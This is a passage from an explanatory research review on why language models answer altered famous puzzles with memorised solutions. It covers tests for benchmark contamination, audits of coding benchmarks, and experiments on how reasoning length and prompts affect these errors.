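*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) examined such a conflict in the car-wash question, although that question has no famous original. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies. For 22 replies, Jo gave activations from just before the answer to a second model, trained to answer questions about activations. The second model detected "walk" in 10 of the 16 replies that went on to say "walk" and in 5 of the 6 that went on to say "drive", compared with 17% of unrelated texts. Walking may therefore be Qwen3-8B's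 default, which a long chain of reasoning occasionally overrides.

That evidence is preliminary because it covers only one question and one layer, and the second model's answers depended on how its question was worded. When the activations included the answer "walk", the second model detected it in 11 of 16 cases if asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 if asked what the answer would be.

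For famous puzzles, the evidence is still only behavioural. *The Riddle Riddle*, for example, found that models did worse on altered riddles when they could recite the originals more closely. A direct test would need a model that recites the original puzzle, fails the altered version and solves a control puzzle with the same logic. Researchers could then patch activations between the three puzzles, find the layer where the old answer appears, and check whether the right answer was present in earlier layers. This requires access to the model's activations, which outside researchers lack for the leading commercial models. The largest model in the studies above is Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, and most of the others have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

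## How can contamination, template recall and lack of ability be told apart?

Researchers can tell template recall from lack of ability by comparing a model's answers to the original problem, the altered problem and a same-logic control. Contamination is harder to establish because it depends on what was in the training data, which most developers keep secret. Several tests can detect signs of it, but all miss some kinds of contamination, and some give false positives.

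### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Original | Altered problem | Same-logic control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contamination: the model has stored this solution but can't solve similar problems | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Template recall: the model could solve the altered problem, but the familiar wording triggers the old solution | Right | Wrong, usually with the old answer | Right |
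| Lack of ability: the model can't solve such problems and has not stored a solution | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

A model that answers "no" to both chameleon puzzles but solves the version about football fans fits the middle row. The other two rows differ only on the original, and that difference can mislead. If an edit makes a problem much harder, a model may solve the original without having seen it before, then fail both the altered problem and the control, just as a contaminated model would. A fourth problem with the original's logic but new wording helps separate these two cases, because a model that can solve such problems should get it right, while one that has only stored the original's solution should fail.

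More than one of these explanations can also apply to the same wrong answer.

### Searching for signs of the test problems

The most direct contamination test searches the training data for the wording of the test problems, so it requires access to that data. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) searched OLMo 2's public training data for 15 consecutive words from the middle of each MATH-500 problem and found a match for 183 of the 346 problems that were long enough.

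When a model's training data are secret, researchers sometimes search the web for the test questions instead. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 academic and professional subjects. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences, and 13.8% of the questions met both conditions. However, a page on the web may not be in a particular model's training data.

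Their estimate that contamination had raised scores by 4 points is weaker still. They multiplied the accuracy (0.74) by the share of contaminated questions (0.138) and a fixed factor of 0.4, which gives about 0.04. This calculation does not compare how well models did on contaminated and uncontaminated questions. Text matching also misses most semantic duplicates, as it did in the published filters.

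Other tests use the probabilities that a model gives to each token of a test problem. They work only if the model's developer makes those probabilities available. The simplest test averages their logarithms over the *T* tokens of the text:

score = (1/*T*) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

A model should give a higher score to text it has seen before. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this with two 8-billion-parameter models trained identically, except that one model's data also contained copies of test questions. They measured how often a question the model had seen scored higher than one it had not, where guessing would give 50%. For MMLU, the figure was 53% after one copy, 72% after 16 copies and 100% after 64 or more. The test therefore detects questions that were repeated many times, but not those that appeared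 only once.

Translation can hide contamination from this kind of test. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small models on Arabic translations of MMLU test questions. All four then scored 3 to 11 points higher on the English originals than models trained without the translations. Some of this gain may come from extra practice, because the comparison models trained on fewer questions. A token-probability test on the English questions was worse than guessing at identifying which ones the models had trained on in Arabic.

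The order of the questions in a benchmark can also reveal contamination. If the order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should have no preference for the published order. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, split a benchmark into sections and calculated a score for each:

score = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

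If the scores are above zero by more than chance would explain, the model has very probably trained on the file. Unlike most other tests, this one has a known rate of false alarms. Oren and colleagues tried it on a model whose training data contained ten test sets. It detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. The test requires token probabilities and a benchmark whose order is arbitrary. It also misses paraphrases and questions posted one at a time, because a model can't learn the order of the file from them.

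### Finishing a half-shown question

Another test checks whether a model can finish a problem after seeing only the first part. It needs only the model's output. *The Riddle Riddle* used this test on riddles.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three models the first 60% of each problem's text from several mathematics benchmarks. The table shows how often each model reproduced the remaining 40% exactly.

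| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen2.5 models date from 2024, so they could not have trained on the last two benchmarks in their published form. They succeeded on older problems and failed completely on newer ones, which is strong evidence that they had memorised the older ones. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question and the correct answer, 7, when given the opening words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Llama continued with a different question, about divisors.

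When given only the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen answered 2% correctly and Llama 1%.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems of different lengths. Qwen2.5's accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps increased, as expected when a model has to calculate the answers. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards reliably improved performance on these problems, but random or wrong rewards did not, even though they had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score.

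As with riddles, some problem endings are easy to guess. In November 2026, Anand measured how often this misleads the test, using seven models and 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions. No model wrote the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60%, but after seeing 80%, the models did so in 8.6% of cases. Even on the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven models, the rate was 6.2%. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that remains after the first 80%.

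Looser scoring causes more false alarms, and so do short endings. Some researchers count a completion as memorised if at least 75% of it overlaps with the real ending, with the words in the same order. By this standard, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had memorised 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with eight words or fewer left to complete, but 5.5% of those with 25 or more. Wu and colleagues showed 60% of each question and required an exact match, so their main result avoids both problems.

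Anand also checked whether models from other families could complete each problem. If they could, the ending was probably predictable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seemed to have memorised 22.6% of problems before these were excluded and 11.4% afterwards. For the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, the share fell from 6–10% to less than 2%. This correction isolates memorisation peculiar to one family, but it would also remove problems that every family had memorised.

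The test can also miss contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems in Wu and colleagues' test. DeepSeek fine-tuned that model to make R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which completed only 2.6% exactly in Anand's experiment. The fine-tuned model may have lost the wording of the problems but kept some of the advantage of having seen them, although the experiment did not measure this.

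### Later training can hide contamination

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, show that a model can keep most of the score gain from contamination after the signs of it have faded. They fine-tuned models on test problems with worked solutions, then tried ten detection methods. Several methods could at first distinguish the problems a model had trained on from the others. After the models went through a short period of reinforcement learning, these methods became much less accurate, but most of the score inflation remained.

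The researchers also contaminated models that were already trained to reason. Most detection methods then did little better than guessing, apparently because the models had become more confident on similar problems they had not seen. A model that passes these tests may therefore still be contaminated, especially if it is a reasoning model.

### Comparing scores instead

Some tests check for an unexpectedly high score. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev's *ConStat* (2024) compares a model's results on a suspect benchmark and a similar reference benchmark, using other models to estimate how the two scores normally relate. Suppose models that score 60% on the reference benchmark usually score about 65% on the suspect one. A model that scored 60% on the reference benchmark and 80% on the suspect one would stand out.

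This method needs enough reference models to estimate the relationship. With only five, the fitted curve can overfit random variation in their scores. *ConStat* reduces this problem by adding a hypothetical model that answers at random. But if all the reference models were also trained on the suspect benchmark, a contaminated score will look normal.

Paraphrase tests compare a model's scores on the published wording of questions and on a new wording. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite about 100 MMLU questions, and the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. Qwen3-235B fell by 13.5 points, but GPT-4o rose by 8.9, perhaps because its own wording was easier for it. With so few questions, a model's score can also move several points by chance. A drop does not prove contamination, because the rewriting may have made some questions unclear. Contaminated models may also show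 no drop, since the fine-tuned models in the murder-mystery experiment improved on stories with new wording too.

A model is less likely to have memorised the answers to new problems, but these take a lot of work to write and stop being new once someone publishes the solutions. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 theoretical physics calculations whose answers had not been published. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. In October 2026 they reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 49 of the 50 when it could search the web and run programs. Without web search, it and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46. The researchers can't rule out that some answers leaked, because some of the physicists had used AI tools while working out their solutions.

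The answers were new, but contributors often wrote the problems by changing some details of a calculation from one of their recent papers. One problem changed a published calculation for a five-dimensional universe to four dimensions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used the starting values from the published paper instead of those in the question. It made this mistake only when it had web access, so a model can wrongly reuse an old solution that it has just read, as well as one it has memorised.

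GPT-6 Astra's scores with and without web search differed little, which suggests that it had memorised many of the formulas it needed. Its result therefore shows that it can apply known methods correctly to new cases. A model that makes a template recall error fails to do this.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports from 12 open-source projects. A model has to fix the bug, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because of contamination.

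OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. For example, given a short extract from a bug report about unnecessary database queries, GPT-5.2 gave the function's name and the exact condition that the programmers had added. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints.

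The audit also examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the bug report did not mention. A capable programmer could therefore fail a task that a model could pass by remembering the original code. In one case, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that the hidden tests required but the task did not state.

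OpenAI reported that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but did not report how much contamination had raised the scores. It recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit found that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

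### How much does contamination raise a score?

Evidence that a model has seen a test problem does not show whether this changed its answer. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect directly with 2,048 new programming tasks. In each, the model chose one of four values to complete a program. Only a private list linked the task's code name to the right value, so a model that had not trained on the list could only guess.

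Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model, one on the list entries for half of the tasks and the other on the entries for the remaining half. Each task therefore had one copy trained on its answer and one that was not, so differences in difficulty between tasks cannot explain the results.

| Model and programming language | Accuracy without the answer in training | Accuracy with it | Gain | Gain on reworded tasks | Gain on restructured tasks |
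| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 points | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 points | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 points | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 points | 4.1 | 4.5 |

The gains on reworded tasks were almost as large as on the originals, so a paraphrase test would have missed this contamination. The reworded tasks kept the same code names, which helps explain the result. A reworded mathematics problem may contain no such clue.

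The size of the gains is specific to this experiment. Singh repeated each training example 32 times and then reduced the strength of the fine-tuning by a chosen factor, so other settings would have produced different gains. The fine-tuning also took place after pretraining, whereas most accidental contamination probably happens during pretraining.

Wei and colleagues propose a way to correct the scores of contaminated models. Developers would deliberately plant a few test problems in the training data, with a known number of copies of each. Because the developers know which problems the model has seen, they can work out what a given token-probability score implies about the others. They then estimate the probability *m* that the model has seen a problem and the probability *c* that it would have solved it anyway. The corrected score for that problem is

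*m* × *c* + (1 − *m*) × (1 if the model was right, 0 if it was wrong)

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly, there is an 80% chance that it had seen the problem before, and it would have had a 50% chance of solving it without having seen it. The answer then counts as 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 of a correct answer.

Wei and colleagues tested this correction on simulated sets of MMLU questions in which 30% were contaminated. When the model had been trained on 64 or more copies of each contaminated question, the correction reduced the typical error in its score from 13.1 to 1.8 points. With one copy, it increased the error from 1.8 to 2.3 points. It also worked less well when the contaminated questions were the hardest ones, reducing the error from 29.2 to 15.4 points.

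Ten planted examples were enough to estimate *m*, but estimating *c* took several hundred. The simulation included only exact copies, and the method depends on developers agreeing to plant the problems before training.

### A worked test for template recall

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher writes 100 pairs of original and altered problems and gives both versions to a model.

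| | Altered right | Altered wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original right | 65 | 25 | 90 |
| Original wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The model scores 90% on the originals and 70% on the altered problems, a drop of 20 points. To check whether this could be chance, the researcher looks at the 30 pairs where the model solved only one version. If the edits made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 is

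p = 2 × [C(30,25) + C(30,26) + … + C(30,30)] ÷ 2³⁰ ≈ 0.0003

Here C(30,25) is the number of ways to choose 25 pairs out of 30, and the factor of 2 covers an uneven split in either direction. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation of the split. The standard error of the drop is √(30 − 20²/100) ÷ 100, or about 5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 30 points.

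The model also gets 85 of 100 same-logic controls right. It scores 15 points lower on the altered problems, which have the same logic but familiar wording. The wording therefore explains about 15 points of the 20-point drop. The other 5 points could be because the altered logic is harder, or because stored solutions helped with the originals. The 95% confidence interval for the 15-point estimate is about 4 to 26 points if the two sets of scores are treated as independent. The researcher could use the paired test here too by recording which controls the model solved.

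Of the 30 wrong answers to altered problems, 24 match the answer to the original problem. The model failed the original in only five of the 30 pairs, so it solved the original in at least 19 of those 24. The matches are good evidence of template recall if the answers are numbers that a model would be unlikely to reach by accident, but no evidence if the answers are yes or no, because every wrong answer to an altered problem would then match the original answer.

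The wrong answers to the controls show how often a wrong answer matches the old one by accident. If 3 of those 15 also matched, the researcher would expect about 6 accidental matches among the 30, which leaves about 18 that suggest recall. This count can exceed the 15-point effect of the wording because the model may recall the old answer to a problem it could not have solved anyway.

These results do not show whether the model would have solved the originals without having seen them. To find out, the researcher could add 100 new problems with the same logic as the originals but different wording. A score close to 90% would suggest the model did not need stored answers. If the new problems were as clear as the originals, a score of 50% would suggest it had relied on stored answers for many of the originals.

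### Common flaws

An altered problem may be harder than the original or have more than one reasonable answer. The same-logic control helps detect added difficulty, but it won't detect an ambiguity found only in the altered wording. Several people should therefore answer the altered problems, and the researcher should drop any they disagree on before testing a model. Choosing problems because a model fails them exaggerates the effect, as may have happened with the Unpuzzles.

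Many studies use too few problems. With 30 pairs, a model might solve only the original in eight pairs and only the altered version in two, which is a 20-point drop in accuracy. Even if the alteration had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Asking each question ten times provides less information than testing 300 different problems, because the replies to one problem tend to be similar. Problems that depend on one another also provide less information than independent ones. In Chandra and colleagues' tests, GLM 5.3 solved 21 problems with web search and 26 without it, largely because a single sign error affected a series of linked problems.

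Repeated runs are useful because a single run can't show whether a model fails a problem every time or only half the time. Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once to save time and money, and warn that this makes their scores uncertain.

Graders should not know whether a problem is an original, an altered version or a control. If they know which answer would indicate recall, they may read it into an unclear reply. The answer key also needs checking. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but the physicists who had supplied the problems then found mistakes in their own solutions.

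## Do longer reasoning, better prompts or different training remove the error?

Longer reasoning, better prompts and different training can each reduce the error, but none reliably removes it. Longer reasoning helps with some altered problems and hurts with others. Some prompts appear to work only because they push the model towards the answer the test rewards. Training on varied examples helps with problems of the same kind, but it is less clear whether it helps with other kinds.

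### When longer reasoning makes the error worse

A long chain of reasoning gives a model more chances both to detect that a puzzle has changed and to abandon a correct first reading. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* that the second effect was often larger. Their test set, ReasoningTrap, contains 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles.

One puzzle alters a famous problem in which each pair of rabbits produces a new pair every month once it is old enough to breed, so the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A model without long reasoning got this right. A reasoning model rejected the literal reading as trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. Another prompt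 included an explicit statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs), but a reasoning model treated that statement as a typo.

GPT-4o mini proposed 1,100 unusual changes to 220 mathematics competition problems. OpenAI's o4-mini and then a human expert discarded changes that made a problem contradictory or unsolvable, or that left its solution the same. They kept 84 of the changes.

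Jang and colleagues used two new measures. The first estimates how much of a chain of reasoning follows the old solution. They split the chain into *p* paragraphs and compared the embedding of each one with the embeddings of the old and new solutions:

contamination ratio = (1/*p*) × Σ (1 if the paragraph is closer to the old solution, 0 if not)

The ratio is the share of paragraphs in a chain that are closer to the old solution, so 9 out of 20 gives 0.45. Despite its name, it measures reuse of the old solution within an answer, not leaks into the training data. Accuracy hardly changed until the ratio reached about 0.4, then fell sharply. In the reasoning models' wrong answers, the ratio rose as the chain went on. The measure is rough, because a paragraph that mentions the old method only to reject it may still count as following it.

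The second measure, p-pass@1, counts only the runs in which the model understood the altered conditions:

p-pass@1 = runs understood and answered correctly ÷ runs understood

The score counts only the runs in which a model understands the conditions, so a model that understands them in 80 of 100 runs and answers 40 of those correctly scores 50%. Another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of the reasoning to judge whether the model had understood. The table shows the results on the altered puzzles for six pairs of models. Four pairs compare the same model with long reasoning switched off and on, and the other two compare a model with a reasoning model developed from it.

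| Model | Right, short reasoning | Right, long reasoning | p-pass@1, short | p-pass@1, long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 74.3% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 74.2% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 80.0% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% | 66.2% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 70.1% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% | 40.9% | 39.1% |

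Qwen3-32B got the conditions right in 96% of runs with long reasoning and 84% without it, but gave little more than half as many right answers with long reasoning. On the altered mathematics problems, all six pairs scored 2 to 30 points lower with long reasoning.

The p-pass@1 scores probably make short reasoning look better than it is. A short reply may fit entirely within the 15 paragraphs that the judge sees, so a wrong answer can lead the judge to mark the puzzle as misunderstood, which removes that run from the score. Plain accuracy, which avoids this problem, is clearly higher with short reasoning for the two Qwen3 models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, differs little for DeepSeek and Gemini, and is higher with long reasoning for QwQ-32B. Because the 80 puzzles are variations on only ten classics, poor results on one classic can also change a score substantially.

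Jang and colleagues tested whether length itself was responsible by cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens and inserting an instruction to answer immediately. Accuracy rose from 29.6% to 51.5% on altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but fell from 72.8% to 28.7% on the original problems. A short limit therefore helps only if someone already knows that the problem has been altered and has a simpler solution.

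Other studies have linked long reasoning to errors. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and models tend to reason for too long on simple problems. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with failure on questions about what other people know or believe, and that limiting its length helped.

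These correlations do not prove that length causes the errors, because a model may reason for longer when it is already stuck. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that models recalled analogies more often and later in failed chains than in successful ones. They may turn to a familiar problem after other attempts have failed. The experiment with the token limit is better evidence because the researchers controlled the length.

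### Why reasoning models often do better

Reasoning models still did better than most others on the trivial puzzles that Malek and colleagues wrote. On the altered puzzles from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, each company's "thinking" model beat its "non-thinking" one. OpenAI's o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o got wrong, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 got wrong.

However, o3 and GPT-4o differ in more than reasoning, as do the models in the other two pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 puzzles that Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed, and failed 25 that the older model solved, a difference that could be due to chance.

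Turning reasoning on and off in the same model is a fairer test, and the results are mixed. Yan and colleagues tested two models this way on their simple Chinese problems. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 74% to 82% on the original problems, but only from 21% to 24% on the altered ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 3 points on the originals and lost 2 on the altered problems. But on Ran and colleagues' atmospheric-science problems, reasoning raised accuracy on the altered problems by 7 to 15 points in all four models tested with and without it.

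Malek and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and its "Thinking" version on 64 original puzzles, and the two scored about the same (67% and 66%). On trivial versions of the puzzles, the Thinking model scored 36% and the ordinary model 53%. But the Thinking model also did worse on controls that kept the same logic without the familiar wording, scoring 48% compared with 70%, so it had trouble with easy questions in general. The familiar wording lowered the Thinking model's score by 12 points and the ordinary model's by 17, so there is no sign that reasoning made template recall worse.

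A simple model shows how longer reasoning can help in one test and hurt in another. Let *a* be the chance that a model's first reading follows the old problem, *r* the chance that further reasoning corrects this mistake, and *d* the chance that further reasoning abandons a correct first reading. A model that answers at once is right with probability 1 − *a*. One that keeps reasoning is right with probability

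(1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*) + *a* × *r*

Further reasoning can lower accuracy when a puzzle's new answer is obvious and raise it when the answer takes some calculation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the first reading of an obvious puzzle is right 70% of the time. If further reasoning corrects 20% of the wrong readings but abandons half of the right ones, accuracy falls to 41%. Now suppose that the answer takes some calculation, and the first reading is right only 30% of the time. If reasoning corrects half of the wrong readings and abandons a tenth of the right ones, accuracy rises to 62%. This pattern fits the experiments, since many of the ReasoningTrap puzzles need only a literal reading, while the atmospheric-science problems need calculation.

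Some evidence supports this explanation. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from their mistakes two to three times as often as ordinary models on benchmarks that reward step-by-step calculation. On LogiQA2, a logic benchmark that the study classes as pattern matching, ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher.

Models can also question a mistake without correcting it. *TuringSpace* (November 2026) examined how open-weight reasoning models fail at interactive versions of the visual tests that websites use to tell people from bots. Each failure began with one wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen. The models questioned that belief in 89.4% of attempts but dropped it in only 7.5%. They often relied on an assumption about how such puzzles usually work, which nothing on the screen supported. Because the analysis starts from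 failures, it probably leaves out many cases in which a model dropped a wrong belief and then succeeded.

The effect also depends on the model. Long reasoning nearly halved Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the ReasoningTrap puzzles but made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's, so the error is not an inevitable result of long reasoning. Jang and colleagues suspect reinforcement learning is responsible but did not test which part of it might be.

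The results from 2026 are more encouraging, although they come from different tasks. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely failed an altered atmospheric-science problem after solving the original, and GPT-6 Astra solved almost all of Chandra and colleagues' physics problems, many of which were altered versions of published calculations. Neither set includes famous riddles. *The Riddle Riddle* does, but its models ran without extended reasoning. The researchers switched reasoning off for Qwen3.5 because its replies kept timing out. The results therefore cannot show whether models such as Claude Opus 4.6 would have noticed the missing tricks with longer reasoning.

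### A prompt that worked until it met other instructions

Users can change their prompts even though they can't retrain the model. Jo tried several additions to the car-wash question, asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 each version 20 times.

| Added to the question | Replies recommending driving |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| The role, with facts about the user and their car | 6 of 20 |
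| The role, with the STAR steps | 17 of 20 |
| The role, the STAR steps and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, with further background | 20 of 20 |

STAR (situation, task, action, result) is a format for answering interview questions. It added no information about the car, yet it helped much more than telling the model that the car was parked in the driveway. Jo attributes this to the model having to write down the goal before choosing. In all 17 correct replies, the "task" was about getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it was about the person. This fits Jo's explanation, although a model that already favours driving may also be more likely to describe the task that way.

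*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a follow-up, tested whether the STAR steps still worked as part of a longer prompt. Given the short prompt with the role and the STAR steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 20 runs, and in all 100 runs of a repeat. When the same steps were part of a prompt of more than 60 lines from an interview-coaching app, the model recommended driving in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

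Jo attributes the failure to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage a model to answer before it reasons. In one separate trial, the model's response began with "Walk". The STAR steps that followed established that the car had to be there, and the response ended by recommending driving, but this later reasoning could not change the answer already given.

But that trial was not typical. With the first user profile, none of the 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model had not reasoned correctly even after answering. The long prompt also included instructions to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30–60 words, and either could have caused the failure. Jo did not test this by removing the instructions one at a time. Sonnet 4.6 was also not tested without the STAR steps in the follow-up, so some of its perfect score may be due to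 the newer model.

### Do prompts make a model more selective?

A prompt that makes a model say "drive" more often will raise its score on the car-wash question, whether or not the model takes account of the car. Jo's experiments cannot rule out this effect, because they did not include a version in which walking was the right answer, such as one about going to the car wash to buy a gift card.

Li and colleagues could check for this with CORE-100, their set of 100 scenarios in matched pairs. They measured a prompt's effect by how much it changed a model's selectivity.

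They planned 12 comparisons in advance, testing three prompts on each of four models. One prompt asked the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and the third to break the goal into steps and resources. A fourth prompt, which they analysed separately, asked the model to imagine that the most prominent item or place in the question was unavailable.

| Model | Think step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal | Imagine an item missing |
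| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |

Only one of the 12 planned comparisons showed a reliable improvement, a gain of 0.041 when DeepSeek R1 broke down the goal. Six of the 12 changes were negative. The fourth prompt did the most damage. It left DeepSeek R1's accuracy almost unchanged when a requirement applied, but in another 31% of cases it made the model act on requirements that did not apply.

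On HOB, Li and colleagues' earlier benchmark, prompting Llama 4 Scout to list conditions raised the share of the 500 questions it answered correctly in all ten runs from 51.2% to 57.8%. But on questions where a hidden requirement applied, which the prompt was meant to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The overall gain came from questions without the requirement.

These results do not refute Jo's, because Li and colleagues did not test STAR itself or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The closest of their three prompts to STAR is the one that breaks down the goal. Their standard format also put the answer on the first line of the reply. If they kept that format for these runs, a model told to think first could do so only in a separate chain of reasoning before the reply.

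Stating the missing fact worked better for the weaker models. Li and colleagues tested a relevant clause, such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", against an irrelevant one about the couch's cover. The relevant clause raised accuracy by 16 points more than the irrelevant one for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. For the other models, the difference was at most 7 points. Adding the fact is useful for a user who knows which fact matters, but that user may not need the model's help with the question.

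### Warning a model that a puzzle may be altered

When a famous puzzle has been altered, a prompt can at least warn the model to expect a change. As a warning, Yan and colleagues added either the original problem and its solution or five other altered problems with their solutions. They also combined the original problem and its solution with their earlier instruction that the problem to be solved was correct and should be taken literally.

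| Model | Altered problems right, no help | Original shown | Original shown, with literal instruction | Five other altered problems shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 29.9% | 38.2% | 49.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | 26.6% | 32.7% | 41.3% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.8% | 29.5% | 38.5% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 20.9% | 24.6% | 34.9% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.7% | 28.4% | 29.0% | 27.8% |

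Every warning helped these models, but even o1's best score was far below its 86% on the originals. Showing the models the original seems to have made the difference between the two versions easier to notice, although on competition mathematics Huang and colleagues saw some models copy the original instead.

The literal instruction lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the original problems from 82% to 44%. Yan and colleagues found that models given this instruction often became too strict about wording. For example, when asked whether a game was fair, they questioned the definition of "fair" and gave no answer.

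The largest gain came on problems with no solution. GPT-4.5 recognised 13% of these without help and 58% when given both the literal instruction and another unsolvable problem as an example. DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 3% to 11%. These figures cover only unsolvable problems, so they do not show whether the models also began to reject solvable ones.

Jang and colleagues tried a similar warning with Qwen3-32B, telling it that the problem contained no typing errors and that it had to follow the instructions as written. The most effective of three versions raised accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 42.7%, and on altered problems from the MATH-500 benchmark from 30.6% to 40.5%, without lowering accuracy on the originals. Some of the model's errors therefore probably came from treating the alterations as mistakes, but even with the warning the model failed more than half of the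 altered problems.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues got smaller gains with a longer set of instructions. They told models to read the puzzle twice, solve it in steps and check the answer against the question, and not to use memorised solutions or assume anything the puzzle did not state. Accuracy on the 149 altered puzzles rose in all five open-weight models. The gains ranged from 4.7 points for Llama (30.9% to 35.6%) to 10.1 points for InternLM (26.8% to 36.9%).

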